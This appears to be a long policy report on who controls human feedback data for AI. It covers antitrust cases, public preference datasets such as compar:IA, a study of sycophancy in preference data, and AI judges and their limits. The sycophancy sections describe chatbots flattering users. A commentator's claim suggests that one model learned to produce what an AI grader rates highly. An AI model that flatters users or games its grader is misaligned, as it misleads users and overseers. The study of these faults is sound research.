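A newer dispute concerns home-listing data. Chicago's listing service switched off a feed to the property website Zillow for two days in May 2026, and the two sides met in court in July, according to Lounsberry's *What we learned from Zillow’s courtroom clash with Chicago MLS and Compass* (2026). In September, Zillow lost its bid to force the service to provide the data, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow Loses Antitrust Battle Over Chicago Area Listing Feed* (2026).

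### The European test of indispensability

European courts have been more willing to consider ordering a dominant company to share, but they too set strict conditions. The leading case on data is *IMS Health*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 2004.

IMS Health sold drug companies figures on medicine sales in Germany, broken down on a map of 1,860 areas called bricks. The drug companies had helped design the map and had organized their sales staff around it. A competitor could collect its own sales figures, but customers did not want them on a different map. When the competitor used a very similar map, IMS sued for copyright infringement. The competitor replied that refusing it a licence was an abuse of IMS's dominant position.

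The court said that a refusal to license is abusive only if the rival can show all of the following:

- The material is indispensable for doing business in the market.
- The rival plans a new product that customers would want and the owner does not offer.
- The owner has no objective justification for refusing.
- The refusal would eliminate all competition in a market.

Indispensability is the hardest condition to prove. The claim fails if a substitute exists, even a worse one. If none exists, the claimant must show that creating one would be uneconomic even for a competitor operating on about the same scale as the owner, not just for a small newcomer. In IMS's case, the German court also had to consider how much the drug companies had shaped the map and what switching would cost them.

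The ruling did not itself require IMS to grant a licence, because the European court only explained the law and left the German court to decide the facts. The European Commission had ordered IMS to license the map in 2001, but judges suspended the order and the Commission withdrew it in 2003.

In February 2025 the same court relaxed the rule for some platforms. Google had refused to make an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that the app's owner did not have to prove indispensability, because Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps to use. A chatbot company's private logs would presumably still fall under the stricter rule. The relaxed rule might apply to a site that built its data service for outside customers, but the case concerned making software work together, and it is unclear whether the ruling extends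 to datasets.

### A merger with a data licence attached

The strongest of the four remedies came in a merger case, after CoreLogic agreed to buy DataQuick for $661 million. Both companies sold nationwide collections of American property records, such as each house's owner, last sale price and assessed value for tax. Only one other company offered a comparable collection. Anyone can look up one house at a county office, but assembling the records of the whole country takes years.

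The FTC did not need to wait for prices to rise, because merger law applies to likely future harm. Under its 2014 order, CoreLogic could complete its purchase of DataQuick but had to license the data, including old records and updates, to a new competitor, RealtyTrac, for at least five years. CoreLogic also had to let some of DataQuick's customers leave their contracts early.

In 2018 the FTC said that CoreLogic had failed to provide all the data the licence required, and extended the arrangement by three years. A company that receives data from a competitor cannot complain about missing data until it knows what is missing. DuckDuckGo now raises the same problem about Google in Europe.

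An agency could attach a similar condition to the purchase of a labelling company, though neither Meta nor Scale faced one. The condition would work less well for feedback data, because old feedback on one developer's answers is much less useful to another developer. A newcomer would gain more from the right to hire the same workers.

### Testing an exclusive labelling contract

In a hypothetical case, AI developers spend $200 million a year on doctors' judgements of medical answers, and one labelling company receives half of that money. A leading developer pays the company to refuse such work from every other AI developer for three years, and a rival developer sues.

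The exclusive agreement is in writing, so the rival has an easier start than CREXi had. The rival would first define the market by asking whether many developers would switch to feedback from nurses or AI models if every supplier of doctors' feedback raised its price by 5%. If few would switch, doctors' feedback is a market of its own and the contract covers 50% of it. If many would, the market is wider, and the rival loses if it includes all expert feedback, because the same $100 million is only 2% of a $5 billion market.

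In the 2001 Microsoft case, an appeals court said that exclusive contracts usually have to cover roughly 40% or 50% of a market to be unlawful. The rival would therefore need the court to accept the narrow market. Even then, the developer might argue that it was already buying $40 million of this feedback before the contract, so the contract takes only $60 million, or 30% of the market, away from others.

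The contract's length helps the rival's case. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit upheld a fuel-pump maker's exclusive contracts covering 38% of a market, partly because its distributors could leave on 60 days' notice. A three-year contract with no early exit lasts much longer than that, and a developer may release several models in that time.

The developer has a stronger defence if the rival has substitutes. If the doctors may also work elsewhere, the rival can recruit them directly or go to another labelling company. The Mercatus Center notes that a claim of this kind fails if the rival can replace the input at little or no cost. Labelling companies have grown very quickly in recent years, which suggests that replacements are often available. The rival would have a better case if the doctors had signed terms like those of CoStar's brokers and believed they could not work for anyone else.

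The developer would then offer a justification, such as protecting its secrets or recovering the cost of recruiting the doctors. The rival could answer that a confidentiality clause and a one-year contract would have been enough. Courts weigh such benefits against the harm, so the rival would also need evidence of harm, such as higher prices or worse medical answers.

Slawson doubts that exclusive dealing by buyers of computing power is a significant risk yet, because most AI firms lack the buying power to force it on suppliers. The same doubt applies to doctors' feedback. Unless the developer is the dominant buyer, it has to pay the labelling company enough to make up for the customers that company turns away.

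| Test | Likely result for the rival |
|---|---|
| US exclusive dealing | It could win if doctors' feedback is a separate market and other doctors are hard to recruit. |
| US refusal to deal | It would probably lose, because the labelling company can say it was paid to refuse. |
| European indispensability | It would probably lose if it could build its own network of doctors, even a worse one. |

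A win would probably end the exclusive clause and might bring damages. The rival would still have to pay for the feedback.

### Why safety researchers fit badly

Suppose a university wants the same doctors to judge whether a chatbot sounds too sure of itself. The university doesn't sell a chatbot, so the contract has not made it a weaker competitor. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, stresses that American antitrust law protects competition for the sake of consumers. Even a competitor has to show harm to competition, not just to itself.

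The university's best hope is to sue as a customer. Customers can claim under antitrust law when an unlawful agreement makes them pay more, and a brokerage has proposed a class action against CoStar, now on hold (Law360's *CoStar Gets Antitrust Suit Paused Pending Transfers*). But an antitrust case can cost millions, and the university would recover little. If the exclusive contract raised the price of a $22,500 study by 20%, the university would have overpaid by $4,500, and American law would award it three times that, or $13,500.

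A researcher who wants a company's own chat logs has a weaker antitrust case. The company has signed no exclusive contract, so the researcher can't claim exclusive dealing. The company has also never sold the logs, so there is no earlier deal for a court to restore. In Europe, the researcher would have to identify a market in which the refusal shuts out competition, and a university that publishes its findings for free may not be competing in any market.

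Harm to research might count as harm to quality. The Ninth Circuit's opinion, following the Supreme Court, lists decreased quality, along with higher prices and reduced output, as possible proof of harm to competition. A chatbot that flatters its users is a worse product. If outside tests would push developers to compete on honesty, a contract that prevents those tests could leave every user with a worse chatbot.

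This theory is reasonable, but somebody would have to prove that the contract stopped the research, that the research was likely to find a fault, and that customers cared enough about the fault to make developers fix it. The GPT-4o episode gives some support to the last step, since OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days of releasing it. It also weakens the first, because users noticed the flattery without access to the data.

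Harm to innovation would be easier to show for a company that sells safety tests. If a startup wanted feedback data to rate medical chatbots for hospitals, and the leading developer sold its own rating service, the startup would be a competitor, and in Europe its ratings might count as a new product. A safety group could give evidence to such a company, or to a government agency, which can bring a case without having lost money itself. The group still might not get the data. When an agency makes a merged company license data, it does so to replace lost competition, so it would struggle to justify requiring a license for a university as well.

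### Is data a barrier to entry?

Slawson counts data, computing power and skilled staff as the three key inputs for large AI models, but concentrates on computing power. Across-user learning could make a company with an early lead impossible to catch. Slawson adds that courts are slow, so by the time a company loses a case about exclusive contracts, it may have used them to build a lead that no judgment can undo.

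Slawson therefore wants Congress to loosen the refusal-to-deal test for computing power. A monopolist could then be liable for turning away a new customer, not only for dropping an old one. The customer would need clear and convincing evidence that harming competition was one of the monopolist's motives, but would not have to show that it was the only conceivable one. If Congress extended this change to data, a new AI developer could at least bring a claim for chat logs that the owner had never sold. A university could do so only if it competed with the owner.

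The Mercatus Center replies that data is a cost of doing business like any other. It notes that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, which had been far ahead in September 2023. Google overtook Yahoo in search despite starting with fewer users and less data. The Mercatus Center also argues that having the right data matters more than having a lot of it, and that forcing companies to share data would discourage them from collecting it and put users' privacy at risk.

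The 16 laboratories are strong evidence that a developer can build a good model without ChatGPT's logs, but weaker evidence that it can later compete without them on how well a chatbot treats people over months of use. Ratings and long conversations probably matter more for that than for benchmark scores.

Barnett thinks regulators are trying to punish offences before anyone has committed them. Large technology companies fund many AI developers at once, usually without exclusive rights. Microsoft, for example, lost its position as OpenAI's only cloud provider in January 2025 and gave up its right of first refusal that October. This evidence concerns money and computing power, so it does not settle how often labelling companies sign exclusive contracts, most of which are private. Barnett accepts that a company can harm competition by cutting rivals off from an input, but only if those rivals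 are at least as efficient as the company.

Both the Mercatus Center and Barnett think existing law can deal with real abuses. The Mercatus Center says a dominant AI company would break the law if it bought exclusive rights to a dataset to keep it from competitors, unless it had a good justification or the competitors had a cheap substitute. It concedes that refusal-to-deal claims are hard to win. Existing law therefore works better against exclusive contracts than against a company that keeps its own users' data to itself, which is the more common obstacle for researchers.

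Barnett also wants stronger copyright protection for the material that developers train on. This would help owners get paid, but it would raise licence prices for small research groups as well as large developers.

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff warned that the cloud companies could gain sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The Mercatus Center cites the report for the concern that companies with many users on their other services will pull ahead as public data runs short. It also cites the report as evidence that copyright owners can license their work to AI developers. The two points are compatible because licensed books or news articles do not replace records of how people use a chatbot. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal,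 and their report did not require anyone to share data.

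## Public collections of human feedback

Researchers can rarely use competition law to get feedback data, so most use data that someone has chosen to publish. Arena's partial releases are one source, and the table lists seven others.

| Collection | Who paid | Who contributed | Size | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Anthropic | Paid crowdworkers | About 169,000 comparisons | English | MIT |
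| OpenAssistant (2023) | LAION, a German non-profit, and sponsors | More than 13,500 volunteers | 161,000 messages, 461,000 ratings | 35 | Apache 2.0 |
| WildChat (2024) | Allen Institute for AI | Users of a free chatbot | 1 million conversations, no votes | 68 | ODC-BY |
| PRISM (2024) | Research grants, some from Meta and Microsoft | 1,500 paid participants | About 8,000 conversations with ratings | Mostly English | CC BY, but non-commercial for the models' answers |
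| compar:IA (since October 2024) | French government | Unpaid visitors | 675,000 pairs of answers, 208,000 preferences | Mostly French | Etalab 2.0, with limits on some answers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | NVIDIA | Annotators hired through labelling companies | About 40,000 comparisons | English and about a dozen others | CC BY |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Meta | About 3,200 annotators in five countries | Nearly 200,000 comparisons | 5 | CC BY |

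The first four collections are now mainly of historical interest to developers. The answers in HH-RLHF, WildChat and PRISM come from models several generations old, and volunteers wrote the answers in OpenAssistant. HelpSteer3-Preference has replaced HH-RLHF as a general training set. Community Alignment has far more comparisons than PRISM, though from fewer countries. WildChat has a larger successor, WildChat-4.8M, which adds conversations with newer models such as OpenAI's o1. OpenAssistant's organizers ended the project in late 2023, and compar:IA is now its closest equivalent because it also relies on unpaid members of the public.

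### How compar:IA works

The French Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the government's digital directorate, run compar:IA. They wanted to make French-language training data available without infringing copyright, and to teach people about AI. French made up only 0.16% of the text Meta used to train Llama 2 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*).

The site runs blind comparisons of two models, much like Arena. Visitors first tick a box agreeing that others may reuse the data. They can react to individual messages and vote for one model overall. Afterwards, the site estimates how much energy each answer used. It doesn't require an account, so nobody knows the voters' ages, jobs or countries.

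Before publication, an AI model checks each conversation for personal details. If it finds any, the team leaves out the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of the total. The team does not just blank out names, because software can miss names or change the meaning of the text. The team offers the raw data separately, for research only.

Apart from this filter, compar:IA publishes everything it collects, while Arena has released the text and votes for at most about 3% of its comparisons. Termignon and colleagues counted more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes on compar:IA by February 2026. The vote count probably includes reactions to single messages, since the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* listed 149,000 votes and 93,000 reactions in mid-2026. The ministry has since merged its files into one dataset with about 208,000 preferences.

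About 89% of the conversations are in French. Science, technology and education are the most common subjects, probably because many schools and universities use the site. The team also tagged about 26,000 items as health-related, and most of these are requests for advice. A safety researcher could use them to check whether voters prefer a reassuring answer to one that tells them to see a doctor.

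The licence permits that kind of analysis but restricts training. The makers of proprietary models, and of some open-weight ones, do not allow developers to train on their models' answers. The copy of the data on Mozilla Data Collective, *Compar:IA conversations*, carries a warning about this. In February 2026 Compar:IA offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. If it picked two at random, about 52% of the pairs would contain no proprietary answer, and the limits on some open-weight models would lower that further. A developer who wants to train on French votes may have to discard about half of them.

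### What it costs and what people have built

Termignon and colleagues do not say what compar:IA costs, but the budget of beta.gouv.fr, the government programme that supports it, gives a rough sense of scale. According to beta.gouv.fr's *Bilan 2025* (2026), DINUM put €4.3 million into the whole programme in 2025, down from €5.8 million in 2024, and the programme was supporting 217 digital services in January 2026. One of the programme's funds gave about €2.1 million to 30 services, an average of €70,000 each, and several received €200,000. The Ministry of Culture also pays for compar:IA, so its full cost may be higher than a typical grant.

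Running the AI models is probably a small part of compar:IA's cost. If an average answer has 800 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) and a million tokens cost $10, the 1.35 million answers in the dataset would cost about $11,000. Salaries for the people who maintain the site, check the data and work with schools would cost far more. At the $4.50 per comparison assumed earlier, 208,000 preferences from paid labellers would cost $936,000, though labellers, unlike compar:IA's visitors, follow instructions.

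The team used the votes to build a public leaderboard, which it opened in November 2025 and updates weekly. The startup Bunka.ai sorted more than 175,000 conversations by subject and purpose, and found that people mostly used the models to help with a task rather than to do all of it.

Much less is known about how others have used the data. By February 2026, 778 people had asked for access through the data-sharing site Hugging Face, but anyone can download the same data from a government site without asking. When the team surveyed the people who had requested access, only 25 replied, most of them academics. Eight had used the data to train models, six for research and five for evaluation.

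### Tracing flattery in three collections

When both the votes and the text are public, researchers can study how human feedback affects models. For example, in an October 2026 study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena's public votes and Community Alignment to examine whether people's preferences teach models to flatter.

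Earlier studies often counted any agreement with the user as sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. An AI grader first judges whether a claim is valid, then scores each answer from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit endorsement. In the bat example, the answer that corrects the mistake would score 0 or 1, and the one that quietly accepts it would score 5. The grader matched people's judgements about 92% of the time on a set of 398 examples.

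The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each collection and graded the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. Annotators for Community Alignment chose among four answers, so the researchers split each choice into pairs. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. For HH-RLHF, the gap is 35.5% − 24.9% = 10.6 percentage points.

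| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

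Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is right. Their conclusion fits the data from HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than the data from Chatbot Arena. Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer most when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. The exact size of that preference is uncertain because the researchers reported results for any group with more than 100 examples, and in a group near that size, chance could shift the measured preference by more than ten points either way.

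As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

The way each project collected its data may explain some of these differences. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues suspected would make sycophancy worse. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose as if the requests were their own. Meta recruited people in several countries to study differences in values, and they may have judged more carefully. The three groups also saw different questions and models, so the study can't separate these causes.

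Even a weak preference for agreement can cause problems. If most users' claims in a dataset are correct, people will rightly prefer answers that agree, and a reward model may learn to favor agreement itself. The researchers did not train any models on the three collections to test this. They suggest that developers balance the data before training so that it contains enough cases where the better answer disagrees with the user.

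The collection Meta created came out best of the three. Outsiders can check this result because all three collections are public and the researchers have published their code.

The same paper tested two other possible causes of flattery. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on 30,823 public prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, with an AI judge scoring the answers. Some of the judge's instructions stressed a value such as supportiveness, and others stressed its opposite. Training with the first kind of instruction led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the second. The researchers had picked the 20 values in this comparison because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. For 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

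Personalization had the largest effect. Across 14 finished models, placing a short description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Researchers can't find this cause in feedback data, because it arises after training, but they can test for it with only access to the model.

### How much depends on the collection

A study that used only HH-RLHF would have missed what happened with Arena's voters. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) measured how much such collections differ. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, two WildChat releases and two from Arena. They removed duplicates and giveaways such as privacy tags, then trained a program to guess which dataset each conversation came from using only the user's words.

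The program was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. It did best on HH-RLHF, identifying 86% of its conversations. Differences in subject matter explained little of this accuracy. Suh and Chang also compared datasets in pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Matching the datasets on topic, purpose, length and how users followed up lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%.

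These differences can change research results. Some developers now test chatbots on simulated users, which are models trained to write the human side of a conversation. Suh and Chang trained one simulated user on each dataset and gave each the same 100 school mathematics problems to explain to a chatbot in short messages. One chatbot solved 9.6% of the problems when the simulated user was trained on WildChat and 26.8% when it was trained on ShareChat, a collection of chats that people had posted publicly.

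The choice of training data for the simulated user also affected how chatbots compared. A Qwen model beat a smaller Llama model by about 10 points when the simulated user was trained on ShareGPT, another set of shared chats, but the two were level when it was trained on WildChat. A safety group that uses simulated users to test for flattery could run into the same problem, so it should test with several.

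Suh and Chang's program can also pick out conversations in other collections that resemble those in the collection a researcher is interested in. A sample chosen this way worked better for imitating HH-RLHF's users than a random sample twice its size. This could help a small group that has collected only a few thousand conversations of its own.

The study covers only English and cannot show which collection is closest to ordinary use. People who visit a comparison site may be testing the models, and people who share a chat publicly have probably picked an interesting one. The obvious check would be to compare the collections with a random sample of a popular chatbot's logs, but only the company that runs the chatbot has those.

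### The case for a shared supply

Most public collections of human feedback are gathered once and not updated. Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025), in *The future of open human feedback*, argue for a permanent supply that anyone could use and add to. They looked for lessons in projects that already rely on voluntary work, such as open-source software and citizen science.

People would contribute feedback mainly to get a better tool. They would use models specialized for their own needs, and their feedback would improve those models and also go into a general pool. Suppose a group of nurses uses a model that helps write up patient notes. Each correction improves the next version, which gives the nurses a reason to keep correcting the model and the developer a reason to keep running it.

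This is the loop that Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning, except that competitors can use the data too. Users are still tempted to leave the work to others, because a nurse who never corrects anything also gets the improved model. The temptation should be weaker in a small group, where one person's corrections make a visible difference, than among the millions of users of a general chatbot.

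compar:IA offers a simpler reward, which is free use of many models. It pays nothing and gives no badges or rankings, and it had still drawn more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. Much of its growth now comes through teaching. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it during 2026 through Pix, a national platform for digital skills. If one in ten cast a single vote, that would add 150,000 votes, but students doing an assigned exercise may vote carelessly, and the data would lean even further towards schoolwork.

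A continuing supply of votes helps keep the data current, because the ministry can add new models as they appear. It had more than 115 at the latest count. But each preference involves two models, so 208,000 preferences average only about 3,600 per model. That is enough to rank a model but far fewer than the 169,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Developers also cannot count on the ministry to collect votes on a model they have not yet released.

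Privacy conflicts with the incentive. The nurses' corrections would be valuable because the notes are real, but nobody could publish them for the same reason. Termignon and colleagues report that people are already reluctant to enter confidential work on compar:IA because anything they type may become public. They suggest separate arenas for particular professions, with known participants and tighter access. Researchers could then study the nurses' feedback under an agreement, but it would no longer be openly released.

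Openness also makes cheating easier. compar:IA keeps only short-term session numbers, so its team can't tell whether a voter has come back under a new one. If a model has won half of its 3,600 votes and a supporter adds 200 fake wins, its share rises to 52.6%, which could move it past close competitors on the leaderboard. Requiring accounts would make this harder, but would probably drive away some honest visitors and would give the team more personal data to protect. Publishing the text lets outsiders look for signs of fake votes, such as the same prompt repeated hundreds of times.

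### Who keeps open feedback going

Large AI companies paid for three of the seven collections in the table and then released them for free. NVIDIA published comparisons it had bought from labelling companies, whose contracts often forbid this. It benefits when others train models, because it sells chips to almost everyone who does, while companies that compete mainly on their models have more to lose by sharing data. Anthropic's collection dates from 2022, before the company sold a chatbot, and contains none of the feedback that Claude's users now give.

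These companies cannot easily take back data that people have already copied under an open licence, but they decided what the existing collections contain and can decline to release more.

The other projects depend on large companies in smaller ways. WildChat needed OpenAI's models to attract users. compar:IA first ran on free computing credits from Google, Microsoft and others, and now pays for each answer itself. It still needs AI companies to sell it access to their models and to let it publish the answers.

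Lambert observes that no open model has come with fully open preference data and collection methods. This seems fairest as a comment on competitive models, because OpenAssistant released its data, its website code and models trained on that data in 2023, though it was a small research project even then. compar:IA publishes its votes and software but does not make a model, and Termignon and colleagues do not describe any developer releasing a finished model with all of its preference data.

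Public funding for compar:IA is uncertain because beta.gouv.fr decides every six months whether to keep investing in a service, based on what it has achieved. Compar:IA's results are hard to show because most people who download the data never report how they used it. Other governments may eventually share the work. According to the French Ministry of Culture, Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania are testing versions of the site, though the countries have not yet agreed on how to run it together.

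## Feedback written by AI models as a substitute

Public collections of human feedback are small, and their funding is uncertain. These limits would matter less if AI models could judge answers as well as people do. A university could then produce its own feedback on any model it can run, without asking a labelling company, a forum or a chatbot's maker for data. This possibility is the strongest objection to worrying about who controls human feedback, and the objection is partly right.

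### From written principles to a trained model

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback in training. People wrote a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model applied them.

The model first answered a prompt. It then criticized its answer against one principle, such as truthfulness, and rewrote it. After several rounds with different principles, Anthropic trained the model on the prompt and the final version. In the bat example, a first draft might accept the user's mistake, and a later draft might correct it.

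Next, an AI judge replaced the labellers. It received a prompt, some principles and two answers marked A and B, and picked the answer that better fitted the principles. Early judges gave no reasons, so developers checked whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word. Newer judges usually explain their reasoning before they choose. These choices then replace human comparisons in training the reward model, and the rest of RLHF stays the same. Anthropic still used people's comparisons to teach the model to be helpful, and used AI feedback to teach it to be harmless.

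Unlike a constitution, which covers every prompt, a rubric usually covers only one. Lambert gives the example of a curator who asks for five mysterious artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric's ten items include hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as writing clearly. A judge checks each answer against the items, and the score is used as the reward in training.

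Labelling companies sell rubrics written by experts, but a language model can also write them. In one method for science questions, the model receives a correct reference answer, which somebody still has to supply, and instructions to write 7 to 20 rubric items. Each item is worth up to 5 points, with 1 or 2 points off for common mistakes.

### What a judgement costs

According to Lambert, one human preference costs from $1 to more than $10, and one AI judgement costs less than a cent. The table uses one cent per AI judgement and the $4.50 per human preference assumed earlier.

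| Who judges 100,000 pairs of answers | Cost |
|---|---|
| People | $450,000 |
| An AI model | $1,000 |
| An AI model, with people also judging the hardest 10% | $46,000 |

An AI judge that reasons at length costs more than a cent per judgment, but still far less than a human annotator. AI feedback therefore lets groups experiment with RLHF even if they could never afford a labelling contract.

Lambert describes the finding behind the last row. Some early studies found that AI feedback could completely replace human feedback, especially when they tested models only on chat. Later studies, which also tested skills such as reasoning, got the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to an AI judge. NVIDIA has similarly combined human preferences from Scale AI with AI feedback.

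Lambert says that no study has yet focused on the right balance between human and AI feedback across a wide range of subjects, but expects that AI feedback will never fully replace human data. Many AI companies regard their human data as a major advantage over competitors. Their spending on it suggests that they are right, but outsiders cannot check how much the data improved their models.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

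Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is much noisier than AI feedback but much less biased.

Suppose each labeller picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and makes mistakes at random. A majority vote of nine labellers would then be right about 90% of the time. Suppose also that an AI judge picks correctly in 85% of pairs but always gets the other 15% wrong because it favours long answers. It would be more accurate than any single labeller, but asking it nine times and taking the majority vote would still give 85% accuracy. A reward model trained on its choices would learn the same preference for length.

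Nine labellers would cost $40.50 per pair, so few developers would use them for everything. People also share some biases. If most labellers like flattery, collecting more votes will not remove that bias.

AI judges often favour their own answers, as Arena found, and they may change their choice when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. A developer can show each pair in both orders and average the results, but that does not correct a preference for long or familiar-looking answers.

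An AI judge can also seem accurate while ignoring a minority. Suppose 80% of people want a blunt answer to a question about their failing business and 20% want a gentle one. A judge that always picks the blunt answer agrees with people 80% of the time, but it is wrong for everyone in the minority. Feedback from many different people would record this split, which the judge's single choice hides.

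### Can AI models judge safety research?

AI judges are hardest to trust on questions with no checkable answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

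At first, researchers' preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident judgements, using only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

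| Judge | Agreement with the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| Experienced researchers | 77% (estimate) |
| Claude Fable 5, highest reasoning effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, low reasoning effort | 48% |
| Guessing | 50% |

None of the other models did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly ahead of chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, which did no better (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

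Baig and colleagues found two causes of the models' mistakes. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the probability a model assigned to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the other 74 pairs, which is one reason the researchers think future models could catch up.

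Showing the models examples of researchers' past judgements helped some models but not others, so more human data does not always make a model a better judge. In their explanations, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The 77% is also uncertain. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people. The figure is 83% for the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test did not give enough resources for a considered opinion. Ten researchers may also be wrong about which projects would succeed.

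*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last problem by creating a known answer. It reconstructs experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and pairs each with a second version that has one deliberate flaw. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sound version both times. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on TASTE, scored 77.9%. Human checkers estimated that about 14% of the 1,858 pairs were themselves faulty, so even a perfect judge might not reach 100%.

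The models in *Tampered ML* tended to choose flawed experiments that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Even so, the two results suggest that an AI judge is much more useful for finding a definite error than for deciding which research is worth doing.

### What AI feedback still needs from people

People have to decide what the judge should reward. Anthropic has updated its constitution over the years and has experimented with letting outside groups write principles for a model. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and has trained reasoning models such as o1 to consult written policies.

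Published principles state what the developer wants, which outsiders can rarely find out when the feedback comes from humans. Researchers can compare the finished model's behaviour with these principles. But if the model flatters people despite a rule against flattery, researchers cannot tell whether the AI judge misapplied the rule or another part of the training caused the fault unless the company shares the judge's decisions.

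People also have to check the AI judge, but this takes far less human data than training does. A random sample of 1,000 human comparisons can estimate, to within about three percentage points, how often the judge agrees with people. At $4.50 per comparison, the sample would cost $4,500, which a small group could afford. Free public datasets of human preferences can sometimes be used instead.

The sample has to be larger if the researcher wants to measure the preferences of minorities. A group that makes up 5% of the population would supply only about 50 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the margin of error for that group would be about 14 percentage points. Experts also cost more than ordinary labellers. The scoring and discussion for TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the finished test.

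Anthropic holds the TASTE judgements, and AI safety researchers can request the test and the full set of human feedback through a form. Anthropic can share these judgements more easily than chat logs because they don't include users' private conversations. If Anthropic posted the test publicly, future models might train on the answers.

Checking an AI judge once is not enough, because a model trained against it may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's view and does not show how OpenAI trained the model. A researcher could test it by having both people and an AI judge score the model's answers, then checking whether the AI judge gives higher scores.

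The best check on a chatbot used in private over many months would be the reactions of its own users, which only the company has. AI feedback can replace much of the human data needed for training, but not those reactions.

### The companies that own the judges

Many of the best AI judges are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also hold some of the largest stores of human feedback. Anyone can pay to use these models, but the companies' terms restrict what customers may do with the results.

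OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid consumers from using a model's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Education Terms* contain the same ban. Its agreement with business customers has a similar rule but allows a "Permitted Exception". One version of the *Business Terms* lets customers build models that classify or organize data, provided they do not distribute them. A reward model might qualify, since it only scores answers. If so, a university could train one on judgements made by OpenAI's models but could not release it for others to check.

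Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, forbid customers from using its services "to train competing AI models" without its approval. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* describes a broader rule that requires customers to get written permission to train any AI model. Google's terms for Gemini are also meant to stop customers from building competing models.

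The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses make no exception for academic research. A university does not usually compete with these companies, but a chatbot it releases to the public might.

| What a researcher wants to do with a closed model's judgements | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Grade answers for a published study | Probably allowed, since the study trains no model |
| Train a reward model and keep it private | May be allowed by OpenAI; Anthropic may require permission |
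| Train a general chatbot and release it | Risky without permission from either company |

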